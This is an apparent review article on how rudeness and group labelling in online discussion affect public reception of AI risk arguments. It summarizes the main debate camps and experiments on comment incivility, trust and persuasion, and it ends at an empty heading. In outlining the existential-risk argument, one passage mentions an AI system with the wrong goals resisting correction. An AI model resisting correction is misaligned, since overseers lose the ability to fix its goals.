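# How Incivility and Identity Framing Affect the Reception of AI Risk Arguments

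## The AI risk debate and how its reception is measured

The reception of an argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is its effect on how large listeners judge the risk to be, which policies they support, how far they trust the speaker and whether they are still willing to discuss the matter. Incivility, meaning speech that breaks norms of respect between people who disagree, can change all of these even when the argument stays the same. So can identity framing, which presents a claim or its speaker as belonging to a social group, making acceptance of the claim look like siding with that group.

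Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers have studied incivility and identity framing for years, mostly in subjects such as election campaigns, health, climate change and nanotechnology. Experiments on AI are fewer and newer. How far the older findings apply to AI depends on what people in the AI debate argue about, who they are, and what experimenters count as an effect.

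### What AI risk arguments claim

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future. The usual argument is that companies keep building more capable systems and may soon build ones that outperform people at nearly everything, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system will pursue the goals its makers intended. According to this argument, a system with the wrong goals could resist correction, and humanity might not get a second attempt at building one safely.

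In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast from episodes released between 2018 and 2026. The pessimists' main concern was loss of control. Twelve speakers described a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, whose goals leave no place for humans. Some optimists replied that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others argued that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do such harm because it is designed by engineers rather than shaped by evolution.

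Present harms are damage that people attribute to AI already in use, such as biased decisions, job losses or harm to children. Arguments about them start from cases, but much of what people say about job losses is also about the future. Forecasts accounted for 47.8 percent of the underlying disagreements about jobs that Koçak and colleagues identified.

A person can accept arguments about both existential risk and present harms without contradiction, but some critics think the two compete. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this the distraction argument, which holds that attention to AI existential risk draws talent, money and public concern away from harms that people suffer now. However, the name of a field or camp is a poor guide to what its members work on. *Whose Safety?* (2026), an analysis of 2,182 AI safety papers, found only 28 (1.3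 percent) on catastrophic risk and none that named Black communities.

### The main camps

In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen sorts the participants into groups and warns that a person's affiliation does not reveal their exact beliefs. Justen also discloses working for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which receives money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work.

Safety advocates hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they want research, regulation or a halt to prevent it. The camp grew out of online forums around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. It reached a wide public in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the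 AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head companies that build the technology. Some safety advocates see Anthropic as the cautious company that may prevent a catastrophe, while others call it hypocritical. Many in the camp now also worry about job loss, child safety and concentrated power.

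Critics who focus on AI's present harms come largely from research on fairness and bias in the mid-2010s, including work from 2016 that revealed racial bias in facial recognition and prison sentencing tools. Prominent figures include Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Joy Buolamwini. Their concerns now also include energy use, copyright and the treatment of data workers. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that shares this focus, rejects the idea that the industry's path for AI is inevitable, and says its objection holds even if the technology works.

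Accelerationists believe that faster AI progress is good and most regulation is harmful. The effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement formed on Twitter in late 2022, and the investor Marc Andreessen popularised a milder version. Accelerationists argue that delay means lost lives and missed breakthroughs, that regulation gives governments new means of control, and that large companies can use safety rules to shut out smaller rivals. They also cite nuclear power, where they believe a similar fear of catastrophe led to crippling regulation (UnHerd, 2025).

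Populist opponents of technology companies object mainly to who controls AI. In April 2026, jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* defined AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as an elite political project to resist. Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene have spoken for this camp on the American right, raising worries about jobs, children and religious values. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* contrasts these nationalist populists with the technology libertarians in Donald Trump's coalition. In July 2025, Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, on the left, joined Bannon and Greene in opposing a proposal to punish states for regulating AI, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

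Hostility between AI safety and AI ethics researchers shows more in public than in research papers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes disputes between them, on social media and elsewhere, that escalate quickly and sometimes end in personal confrontations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to classify 3,536 papers from the two fields. The model classified only 32 of them as "radical confrontation", meaning an active effort to discredit the other side, and 95.4 percent as disengagement.

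### Incivility and identity framing

Researchers disagree about what makes speech uncivil. One tradition bases its definition on politeness. In *Uncivil yet persuasive?*, for example, Vargiu, Nai and Valli (2024) treat any breach of the norms of respectful conversation as uncivil, including name-calling, insults and vulgarity.

Another tradition starts from deliberative norms, the rules that keep public discussion open to everyone. In *Democracy online*, Papacharissi (2004) argued that rude, heated exchanges can serve democracy well, and reserved "uncivil" for messages that threaten democracy, threaten other people's rights or stereotype people by group. Name-calling and vulgarity counted only as impolite. Among 268 messages from political newsgroups, an early kind of online forum, Papacharissi's coders found 59 impolite and 38 uncivil, and only 17 were both. *Beyond Incivility* (2022) draws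 a similar line between uncivil tone and intolerance, and treats intolerance as the main concern for democratic values.

Experiments on persuasion often manipulate only tone, which corresponds to the politeness sense of incivility. This lets researchers vary group labels separately, as identity framing.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Plain | It is hard to deny that developers could lose control of advanced AI, so governments should require safety tests. |
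| Insulting | Only an idiot would deny that developers could lose control of advanced AI, so governments should require safety tests. |
| Group-labelled | Only an accelerationist would deny that developers could lose control of advanced AI, so governments should require safety tests. |
| Both | Only an idiot accelerationist would deny that developers could lose control of advanced AI, so governments should require safety tests. |

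The claim about risk and the proposed policy are the same in every row. If a researcher randomly assigns readers to the versions, differences in their answers show the effects of the insult and the label, and whether the combination has more effect than the two separately. Under Papacharissi's scheme, a coder would class the insulting sentence as merely impolite but might well mark the labelled one as uncivil. Two researchers who report on "incivility" may therefore have tested different things.

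Outside the laboratory, a single word often combines incivility with identity framing. Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers Silicon Valley, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that some accelerationists had turned "doomer" almost into a slur against people who want to slow or regulate AI. The word both belittles a person and assigns that person to a camp, so observation alone cannot separate the effect of the insult on listeners from the effect of group identity.

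### Four outcomes

Researchers usually measure perceived risk by asking participants to rate how dangerous AI seems, perhaps on a scale from 0 to 10. For policy support, they ask how strongly people favour a particular policy, such as compulsory testing or a pause in development. Trust in the speaker covers judgments of honesty, competence and good will. Willingness to discuss is harder to measure because people may say they would join a conversation and then stay away, so some researchers look at actual comments or conversations instead.

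These outcomes can move in different directions. A reader may decide that a rude speaker is untrustworthy and still find the warning convincing. Another may come to fear AI more without becoming more supportive of regulation, because they think governments would only make matters worse. Views about policy can also affect perceived risk. In solution aversion, people doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedy. Whether an insult succeeds depends on which effect its author wanted. In the research that Vargiu and colleagues review, incivility lowers the speaker's credibility and readers' open-mindedness, but it can also draw attention and mobilise supporters.

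How well an argument appears to be received depends partly on whose reaction is measured. Many of the people an online argument reaches are bystanders, who read or hear it without taking part. An advocate may harden the opponent's position while persuading bystanders, or do the reverse, so a researcher who questions only one group will miss the effect on the other.

In a Swiss experiment, for example, Vargiu and colleagues measured persuasion as the change in a participant's opinion after reading an invented online discussion. Before and after reading, 1,340 people rated their opinion on a contested issue, such as the use of transgender people's preferred pronouns, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers varied whether the arguments agreed with the participant's view and whether they opened with respect for opponents or with lines such as "this is insane!!!". The body of each argument stayed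 the same regardless of tone.

### Averages, gaps and effect sizes

An average can hide a large reaction. Suppose equal numbers of supporters and opponents of a technology rate its risk from 0 to 10, then rate it again after reading insulting comments. If the supporters' ratings fall and the opponents' ratings rise by the same amount, the average stays the same even though both groups reacted.

| | Before | After | Change |
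|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Opponents | 6 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| Average of everyone | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gap between the groups | 2 | 3 | +1 |

The main effect of a factor is the difference it makes averaged over everyone. Here it is zero, so a researcher who looked only at the main effect would report that insults did nothing. An interaction is a difference between differences, in this case the opponents' change minus the supporters' change, or 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. Polarization is a widening gap between groups' beliefs, here by one point, and it can occur while the overall average stays the same. The nasty effect is an interaction of this kind, in which uncivil comments under a news item were found to push readers' risk beliefs apart according to their prior values.

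Half a point on one scale may mean more than half a point on another, so researchers often divide a difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. The result is the standardized difference d:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

If the ratings in the example have a standard deviation of 2, each group moved by 0.5 ÷ 2, or d = 0.25. Hedges' g is d corrected for small samples; with 20 people in each of two groups, it is about 2 percent smaller than d. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A small effect is hard to see in individuals because, at d = 0.2, a random person from the higher-scoring group outscores a random person from the other about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

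The correlation r describes how closely two measures, such as trust in scientists and concern about AI, move together. It runs from −1, where one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, through 0, where there is no linear relation, to +1, where both rise in exact proportion. Its square gives the share of variation the two have in common, so at r = 0.1 they share 1 percent of their variation. For two groups of equal size, d = 0.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.1. A correlation from a survey does not show which measure influences the other, or whether something else affects both.

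Detecting small effects also requires large samples. Vargiu and colleagues calculated that two equal groups totalling 788 people would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. With 100 people, the chance drops to about one in six. A small experiment that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence against a small effect. A finding of no effect is good evidence that any effect is tiny only if the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, is narrow and around zero.

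### Borrowed evidence

Much of the evidence on insults and group loyalty comes from research on other topics, but some of it should apply to AI. Few members of the public can check claims about superintelligence, nanoparticles or climate models, so they rely on experts, allies and familiar values. Warnings on all these topics also tend to come with calls to limit an industry. *AI populism's warning shots* predicts that most people who talk about AI or regulate it will care mainly about how it bears on the beliefs and political aims they already hold, as the older research would suggest.

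The AI debate still differs considerably from earlier debates about risk. Many people use AI products daily, while hardly anyone knowingly used nanotechnology when researchers began asking about its risks. Company leaders who profit from AI have signed warnings of extinction, so the debate doesn't follow the usual division between an industry and its critics. Extinction is also a larger and less familiar claim than most of those that researchers have tested, and there is no earlier case to compare it with.

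The greatest uncertainty is about identity. Climate change has divided the parties in the United States for decades, but members of both voted together in the 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws. Koçak and colleagues found that disagreements about AI existential risk and jobs were mainly about forecasts and causes, and warned that they may become conflicts over identity and values. Climate experiments could therefore overstate how strongly group loyalty shapes opinions on AI today, but still describe fairly well what would happen if the parties took fixed sides.

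## How insults in online comments affect readers' beliefs about risk

Scientific American's *More on rudeness, civility, and the care and feeding of online conversations* notes that commenters tend to be a small share of a blog's readers. An online quarrel about a technology may therefore affect public opinion mainly through people who read it without commenting. The best-known experiment on these readers concerns nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the atomic scale.

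### The nanotechnology experiment

Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014), in *The "Nasty Effect"*, tested whether insults between strangers change how risky a bystander thinks a technology is. They chose nanotechnology because most people did not understand it, although more than 1,300 consumer products already contained it. Participants, drawn from a representative sample of Americans, read a post about nanosilver on an invented blog. Nanosilver consists of tiny silver particles that kill bacteria but can contaminate water. A science writer helped the team balance the risks and benefits described in the post.

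Invented reader comments followed the post. *Reader comments reduce credibility of online stories*, by two of the researchers (Brossard and Scheufele, 2013), explains that half the participants saw polite comments and half saw rude ones. Both sets were the same length and had the same mix of support and worry, but the rude set added name-calling or swearing. One rude commenter called anyone who missed the benefits "an idiot", and another called people "stupid" if they ignored the danger to fish. The insults came from both sides, so the experiment compares a rude disagreement with a polite one. It cannot show what happens when only one side is rude, or how either thread compares with no comments.

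Rude comments raised perceived risk among people who opposed nanotechnology and lowered it among those who favoured it, according to the summary in *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*. The university's press release, *Trolls win* (2013), reports that among people who saw rude comments, the highly religious were more likely than the less religious to consider nanotechnology risky. Anderson and colleagues also examined familiarity and suggested that people who knew the subject well might react less to insults, but their abstract reports polarization only by religiosity and prior support.

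Paul Basken of *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, whom Scientific American quotes, gave figures for participants who were already wary of nanotechnology:

| Perceived risk among wary readers | Polite comments | Rude comments |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | 32% |
| High | 46% | 52% |
| Neither (the remainder) | 11% | 16% |

The figures show a single group becoming more worried, not the widening split that Basken described. To show polarization between groups, Basken would also have needed to give the answers of nanotechnology's supporters. The largest change was a fall in the share who saw low risk, and the share who saw high risk rose by only about half as much.

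Accounts differ on whether the insults also raised perceived risk on average. Brossard and Scheufele write that a personal attack was enough to make participants see a greater downside to the technology. In an NPR interview published by WFDD, Brossard said that people who saw the rude comments became "more against the technology". The paper's abstract reports only the two interactions, and according to the press release, name-calling could raise or lower perceived risk depending on the reader. Both accounts could be true if opponents' fears rose by more than supporters' fears fell, but the claim of a general rise comes from the team's remarks to the press, not from its abstract.

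The reported sample size also varies. Brossard and Scheufele give 1,183 participants, the press release and Basken give 2,338, and Poynter (2013), relaying a newspaper report, gives 2,000. Since 1,183 is about half of 2,338, the larger number may cover a whole survey and the smaller one only the people in this comparison, but this is a guess. The safer figure is 1,183 because Brossard and Scheufele co-wrote the paper and published that number under their own names.

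### Why insults might push readers apart

Anderson and colleagues proposed that uncivil comments make people who know little about a technology rely more on mental shortcuts, such as religious values or general trust in science. A reader who finds the discussion hostile pays less attention to the information in the article and judges the issue by values they already hold. Two readers with different values can then disagree more after reading the same balanced article.

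In the NPR interview, Brossard described a slightly different process, in which rudeness itself is the shortcut: a reader might take angry comments as a sign that something is wrong with the technology. Under this explanation, most readers should become more worried, whereas under the first they should divide according to their values. The reported interactions fit the first explanation better.

These findings support the theory only moderately, because the paper's introduction also allows for the opposite result. Anderson and colleagues suggested that people who rely heavily on a value such as religiosity might take less notice of new information, including the comments, which would weaken the effect of incivility. A theory that fits either outcome gets less support from the one that occurs. Values can also divide readers without any insults, as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits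 of nanotechnology* found with balanced information, so the nasty effect has to be division beyond what values alone produce.

A third possibility is that readers take sides. Everyone in the rude condition saw insults aimed at their opponents and at people like themselves. Experiments reviewed in *The Impact of Comment Slant and Comment Tone on Digital Health Communication* (Lu and Tu, 2024) suggest that people may rate an uncivil comment as civil when they agree with it, while still noticing incivility from the other side. If so, the apparent retreat to values could partly be annoyance at the opposing commenter. An experiment in which both sides are always equally rude cannot separate the two explanations.

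### The Zurich replication

Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014) report in *Incorporating Science Communication Research into the University Classroom* that the nanotechnology study influenced the commenting policy of the magazine *Popular Science*. A direct replication from the University of Zurich, *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* ("Does the nasty effect exist?"), appeared in 2020.

The Zurich researchers surveyed 162 people online, randomly assigning each to read about either nanotechnology or nuclear power, and measured how strongly they held their prior attitudes. They found no nasty effect for nanotechnology, the topic of the original experiment. For nuclear power, the only effect of tone they found depended on readers' prior attitudes.

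A sample of 162 is too small to settle much. If the random assignment was even, about 81 people read about each technology. Dividing those 81 by polite or rude comments, and then by support or opposition, leaves about 20 people in each of four groups. Suppose that rude comments really do move supporters and opponents by a quarter of a standard deviation in opposite directions, which makes an interaction of half a standard deviation. With four equal groups, the chance of detecting it would be roughly as follows:

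| People in the comparison | Chance of detecting the interaction | 95% margin of error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 81 (half the Zurich sample) | about 20% | about ±0.9 |
| 1,183 (the original experiment) | about 99% | about ±0.2 |

A study like the Zurich one would therefore miss a real effect of this size about four times out of five, so the failure to find the effect for nanotechnology is very weak evidence against the original result.

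The positive finding for nuclear power is just as uncertain. With so few people, an interaction has to reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so any significant estimate will tend to be much larger than the true effect. Testing two technologies also makes a false positive more likely. Four independent tests, for example, would produce at least one about 19 percent of the time. Finding an effect for one technology and none for the other also doesn't show that the two differ, since the gap between the results could be due to chance.

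If the difference is real, it weakens the idea that insults matter most when people know little, because nuclear power is an old and familiar controversy on which many people already have firm views. According to *Toxic Talk*, a later paper by Anderson and others, incivility in comments polarizes people particularly when they held stronger opinions beforehand. People with firm opinions on a topic are usually familiar with it, so this would be a different route to polarization from the one the team first proposed.

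In September 2020, Lu and Tu showed 522 people a social media post promoting masks against COVID-19, a subject on which Americans already had opinions. The comments below the post either supported or opposed masks and were either civil or uncivil. Uncivil comments lowered participants' intention to wear a mask, with a coefficient of −0.44 (95 percent confidence interval −0.81 to −0.07). The effect also depended on which side the comments took and on what participants already thought of masks. In a model with such interactions, a single coefficient can apply to particular readers rather than the average reader, so this result is weak evidence for a general effect.

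Supportive comments increased readers' intention to wear masks, but less so when the comments were uncivil. People who disliked masks became more willing to wear them when they found no civil comments supporting their own view. Lu and Tu's explanation is that readers use comments to judge whether a post has influenced other people, and a thread full of insults suggests that it has not.

### Trust in politics and in scientists under attack

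Incivility can also affect whom bystanders trust. *The Effects of Political Incivility on Political Trust and Political Participation* (Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg, 2022), a meta-analysis of 35 experiments, found that exposure to political incivility slightly reduced political trust (g = −0.19, 95 percent confidence interval −0.30 to −0.09). The true effect may be even smaller, because the meta-analysis also found some sign of publication bias, the tendency for studies with clear effects to be published more often than those without.

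The effect was stronger in video than in other media, and stronger in the United States than in Europe. Most arguments about AI in comment sections are written, so the effect there would be weaker. Political trust is also a broad attitude towards politicians and institutions, so a reader could lose some of it without changing their opinion of a particular scientist or of what that scientist says about risk.

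In an experiment in Germany, 1,246 people saw two social media posts in which fictional scientists shared interviews about their work. Some participants also saw anonymous comments attacking the scientists' competence and appearance, while the rest saw no comments. On a five-point scale, trust in the scientists averaged 3.39 among people who saw the attacks and 3.65 among those who did not (d = 0.32). The attacks reduced trust more among people who already regarded scientists as a corrupt elite, and more among men than women.

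The attacks did not have the same effect on belief. Participants later rated how much they agreed with a statement attributed to one of the scientists, that rising carbon dioxide levels threaten human nutrition. Those who had seen the attacks agreed slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance. The confidence interval makes a drop in agreement of more than about 0.05 standard deviations unlikely, so this null result is far more informative than the Zurich one. Trust in scientists in general did not fall either.

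Because the comparison group saw no comments, polite doubts about the scientists' competence might have caused a similar drop in trust. In addition, the statement about carbon dioxide appeared in the questionnaire, separate from the insults. Readers might connect a claim with an attack on its author more closely when they see the two together, as people usually do online.

### Who comments and who stays silent

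Bystanders can also decide that a conversation isn't worth joining. Across experiments on political participation, Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg found that incivility had an average effect close to zero (g = −0.02, confidence interval −0.11 to 0.08). This rules out a large average effect in either direction, but the average may hide people withdrawing from one activity and taking up another.

*The Causal Effects of Political Incivility in Social Media Discussions* reports an experiment in which participants used a phone app with a simulated social media feed, where accounts run by the language model GPT-4 discussed politics. The researchers varied how uncivil the feed was. People with the uncivil feed felt less comfortable sharing their views and were less likely to comment on political posts, but they wrote more original posts. Their writing contained more profanity and insults. They also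 came to think worse of the opposing party's voters, while their opinion of their own side stayed the same.

These changes are easy to miss in a count of total activity, because fewer replies and more original posts partly cancel out. The difference matters for public debate because a reply responds to what someone else has said, and a new post need not. Other experiments suggest why some people become hostile and others lose interest. In a survey experiment reported in *Incivility makes me angrier than uncivil disagreement* (Rosenberg, 2025), incivility in news comments made readers angrier and more anxious. *Incivility Diminishes Interest in What Politicians Have to Say* found that uncivil tweets reduced readers' interest in hearing more from a politician, even one from their own party.

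If seeing insults makes people more insulting, hostility can spread from one commenter to the next. *Resolving the Ethical Tension* provides evidence from comment sections, where placing uncivil comments in the middle of a list, without hiding them from anyone, made later users less likely to post uncivil comments.

It is harder to establish whether hostility spreads mainly within groups, because researchers usually have to observe real discussions. People with similar tempers may choose each other's company, and the same news can anger a whole group at once, either of which would look like contagion in the data. Groups also do not always make their members ruder. In an observational study of a newspaper forum, Rains (2017) expected conservatives to become more uncivil as the share of fellow conservatives in a discussion rose, but found that they became less so. People surrounded by allies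 may have fewer opponents to insult, but the correlation cannot confirm that explanation.

### How far the findings apply to AI

No researcher appears to have published an experiment that varies the civility of comments about AI. The closest study is probably *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which tested the wording of articles but did not test insults. Participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of articles, and answered again. Some packets described AI systems in human terms and others avoided such language. Another packet, labelled "Doomsday", contained articles about severe, large-scale risks and was used to check whether a single reading session could shift opinions at all.

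The nanotechnology result depends on readers knowing little about the topic, and AI is now far more familiar than nanotechnology was. If familiarity protects people from the nasty effect, as Anderson and colleagues suggested it might, insults should do less to change opinions about chatbots at work or in schools, where readers can draw on experience. But people learn very little from using a chatbot about whether developers could lose control of a much more capable system. When judging existential risk from AI, many readers may rely on mental shortcuts about as much as the participants who read about nanosilver did.

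Familiarity with AI could also increase polarization. People who have used AI or fear for their jobs have had time to form opinions, and if incivility polarizes mainly those with strong views, AI may now resemble nuclear power more than nanotechnology. There is too little evidence to choose between these possibilities. Under both, rude comments would make worried readers more worried and enthusiasts less worried, so neither gives advocates on either side reason to expect that insults will move the whole audience their way.

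It is also unclear which values would divide readers. Religiosity mattered for nanotechnology, and it may matter for AI, where some populist opponents already appeal to religious values. Prior support for the technology is more likely to divide readers, since it also mattered in the experiments on nuclear power, as did attitudes to masks in those on health.

The German result on trust should apply to AI more easily, because the scientists' posts named no field of research and therefore did not depend on readers' views of a particular subject. Someone who sees strangers ridicule an AI researcher may well trust that researcher a little less, but won't necessarily believe the researcher's warning any less. The findings on silence come from party politics, so they would apply most directly if AI became a partisan issue.

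Researchers could run a proper test fairly simply by measuring people's attitudes to AI, showing them a balanced article about its risks with polite or rude comments, and then measuring perceived risk again. They would need about 500 readers, evenly divided between supporters and opponents of AI, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of half a standard deviation. If each group moved by only a tenth of a standard deviation, they would need more than 3,000.

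## Whether rude advocates persuade less

In experiments, rudeness usually makes arguments seem less rational and speakers less likeable, but it has much less effect on listeners' opinions. The experiments covered party politics, gender, skincare and protest movements, and none concerned AI.

### How rational the argument seems

Popan, Coursey and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the effects of incivility during internet political discussion*, examined whether a good argument is still effective when made rudely. They created fictional political discussions in four versions, with strong or weak arguments and a civil or uncivil tone, and randomly assigned each participant to one version. Liberals and conservatives each judged arguments from the opposing side.

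*Study highlights how incivility can backfire in online political discussions* (Dolan, 2019) describes three experiments with 356 participants in total, or about 119 in each. Incivility greatly reduced how much rational argument participants saw in the discussion, even when the arguments were strong. When the incivility was particularly severe, participants also thought the opposing political group was less rational. Samples of this size can reliably detect an effect of tone only if it is at least about half a standard deviation, so the direction of the result is more certain than its exact size.

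Jason Popan, who led the research, told Dolan that mockery makes even good points look less rational. He added that the team had not looked closely at how people react to rude allies, and that the 2016 presidential election showed mockery can be part of a winning campaign. The experiments also measured what people thought of the argument, which may differ from how much it influenced them. A reader who finds a rude opponent irrational might not have agreed with a polite one either.

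### How people feel about the speaker

Staloch (2023), in *New study indicates that name-calling in politics tends to backfire*, describes an experiment in which Aaron Dusso and Sydnee Perkins showed 2,016 Americans news reports about fictional candidates, some of whom called an opponent "heartless" or "crooked". Participants gave lower ratings to candidates who used the insults, but did not lower their ratings of the targets.

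Both Republicans and Democrats rated Democratic candidates lower for name-calling. Democrats also rated Republican candidates lower for it, but Republicans did not. The Republicans' leniency is unusual, because in most of the studies that Vargiu and colleagues review, people penalise incivility from their own party about as much as from the other.

*Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, a study of expert evidence in sentencing decisions, found that being dislikeable made experts less persuasive, but being likeable did not help. Good evidence from a disliked expert could count for about as much as weaker evidence from a likeable one. Better evidence was still more persuasive regardless of how likeable the expert was, so an unpleasant manner weakened a good case but did not make it worthless.

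### Whether opinions move

Vargiu and colleagues expected incivility to make arguments less persuasive. In their Swiss experiment, the civil and uncivil versions differed only in two opening sentences, but participants rated the uncivil discussions as considerably less polite (d = 0.83).

Tone made no significant difference to opinions overall. Of the 1,340 participants, 41.4 percent moved towards the argument they read, 26.3 percent moved away from it and 32.0 percent did not move. Incivility slightly reduced persuasion (d = 0.12), but only when the argument supported what the reader already thought. The researchers suggest that people may judge bad behaviour more harshly when it comes from their own side, which psychologists call the black sheep effect.

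The researchers repeated the experiment in the United States with posts by a fictional independent candidate for Congress. The posts argued for or against requiring parents' consent for teenagers' gender transitions, and the uncivil versions dismissed other opinions with vulgar language. The analysis covers 1,845 people, although the paper's abstract gives 1,820. Tone again made almost no difference (d = 0.04), and the small loss among people who already agreed did not reappear. With this sample size, the margin of error is about ±0.09, so even a small average effect of d = 0.2 is unlikely.

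This is good evidence that rudeness does not make a message much less persuasive, but even the polite messages may have persuaded too few people for a large drop to be possible. Almost three quarters of the Americans gave the same answer before and after reading.

The civil version may also have been weak. In a pretest, a neutral version did not differ significantly in perceived politeness from either of the others, so the team used an openly respectful one. Its candidate said he could respect people who thought differently, which may have made readers more comfortable keeping their own opinion. These experiments therefore compare rudeness with polite concession, and a firm statement that was neither rude nor conciliatory might have persuaded more people than either version.

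In Switzerland, the researchers also removed 1,394 people for failing an attention check, a failure rate of 48 percent. The comparison is still fair if the civil and uncivil groups lost similar people, but the result applies to careful readers. People who skim might react more to tone and less to the argument. Still, the exclusions probably do not explain the Swiss result, because only 49 people failed the check in the American study and tone had almost no effect there either.

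An average effect near zero can also result from opposite reactions that cancel out. Vargiu and colleagues predicted that incivility would persuade people with populist attitudes, who see politics as a struggle between ordinary people and a corrupt elite. The prediction failed in Switzerland but held in the United States, where the effect of incivility on opinion change differed by 1.21 points between the bottom and top of the populism scale, with opinions measured from 0 to 10.

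The average American in the study scored about 60 percent of the way up the populism scale. If incivility made no difference to that person, the model implies the following effects:

| Reader's populism score | Effect of incivility on movement towards the argument |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible | about −0.7 points |
| Average | about 0 |
| One standard deviation above average | about +0.2 points |
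| Highest possible | about +0.5 points |

Few people are at either extreme, so for most readers the effect would be a fraction of a point. The researchers think populism may matter more in the United States because its politics are more divided and more hostile to the establishment, but this is a guess, since the effect appeared in only one of the two countries. Less agreeable Americans were also more open to uncivil messages, which suggests that the reaction may depend as much on temperament as on politics.

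### When experts are rude

Garcia‐Marques, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *The Dr. House Effect*, found that rudeness can help an expert persuade. They named the effect after a television doctor whose patients tolerate his rudeness because he is usually right. In two experiments, high school students heard a message about skincare from either a dermatologist or a teenager's mother. In the impolite version, the speaker said "You may not get any prettier, but your skin can" in a cold, arrogant voice. In a third experiment, American students read a similar message.

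The impolite expert persuaded people more than the polite one in all three experiments (d = 0.45, 0.52 and 0.41). Politeness seemed to help the non-expert in the first two but made no significant difference in the third. The researchers measured agreement with the message and participants' intentions to care for their skin, so the result goes beyond how competent the speaker seemed.

The evidence is weak. The experiments had 96, 91 and 78 participants, divided among four versions. In the first two, the researchers assigned whole school classes to a version, so existing differences between classes could be mistaken for effects of politeness. The third avoided this problem, but the difference between its polite and impolite experts is not statistically significant by the usual two-sided test (p is about 0.08, above the conventional 0.05 threshold).

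It is also unclear why rudeness would make an expert more persuasive. Listeners saw the polite messages as stronger attempts to persuade them, but accounting for this did not remove the effect. Garcia‐Marques and colleagues suggest that surprise may play a part, since people do not expect an expert to insult them. If so, the advantage could fade for an expert known for being rude.

An AI scientist is more like the dermatologist than an activist is, but few people dispute the value of skincare. Listeners who disagree about AI may also disagree about who counts as an expert, and those who reject a scientist's authority might react to the scientist's rudeness as they would to anyone else's.

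### Whether listeners hear an insult

Listeners also differ in what they consider rude. In *Incivility Does Not Exist*, Vargiu, Nai and Garzia argue that incivility exists only as a perception, which depends on context. Their paper, in the April 2026 issue of *The Journal of Politics*, is a registered report, so they set out their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

In one study, 1,884 Americans saw pairs of fictional candidates who each insulted or ridiculed opponents, with the details around the attack varied. Participants rated how uncivil each attack was on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated attacks 4.2 points more uncivil when the candidate valued strength over empathy, and 3.6 points more uncivil when the campaign was already nasty. The researchers had expected people to be more tolerant when rudeness was normal for the candidate or the campaign, and none of their preregistered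 hypotheses held up.

Party also mattered, although this had not been predicted. Participants saw attacks from their own party's candidate as 2.7 points less uncivil, and attacks from the other party's candidate as 3.9 points more uncivil, than attacks from a candidate of unknown party. People who felt marginalised, or who had stronger populist beliefs or authoritarian tendencies, also tended to see less incivility.

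These differences are a few points on a 100-point scale, too small to justify the claim in the title. Individual ratings varied much more, with a standard deviation of 23 points, and the details the researchers changed explain only a little of that variation. The experiment also had no polite candidates, so it cannot show how much an insult lowers a candidate's rating.

The study does suggest that seeming uncivil can make a speaker less popular. Candidates described as valuing strength over empathy scored 6.2 points lower on a warmth scale, and the researchers estimate that about half of this drop came from people seeing their attacks as more uncivil. That estimate is less certain than the drop itself, because the researchers could randomly assign the candidate's description but not how uncivil participants found the attack.

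### Why the results differ

The experiments had different speakers and measured different outcomes, so their results can all be true.

| What people read or heard | Outcome | Effect of rudeness |
|---|---|---|
| Political arguments from the other side | How rational the argument seems | Large drop |
| News of a candidate calling an opponent names | Rating of the candidate | Drop, except among Republicans judging Republicans |
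| Arguments about gender and sex | Change of opinion | Little or no average effect |
| Skincare advice from an expert | Agreement and intentions | Increase, in small samples |

The sharpest contrast is between the large drop in perceived rationality and the lack of an average effect on opinions. Popan and colleagues asked people to judge arguments from political opponents, and these people may have had little intention of agreeing anyway. Vargiu and colleagues included arguments from both sides and asked only whether readers' own opinions had changed. Some of their readers may also have disliked the rude speaker but taken in the argument because the insults made them pay attention.

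The target of the insult may matter as well. The rude candidate dismissed other opinions in general, while the rude dermatologist insulted the listener's looks and then offered help. An AI safety advocate who calls a company reckless is attacking a third party, so the many listeners with no connection to the company have less reason to feel insulted than its employees do. These listeners may therefore react like bystanders reading an online quarrel, who can become more divided even when their average opinion stays the same.

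### The case for confrontation

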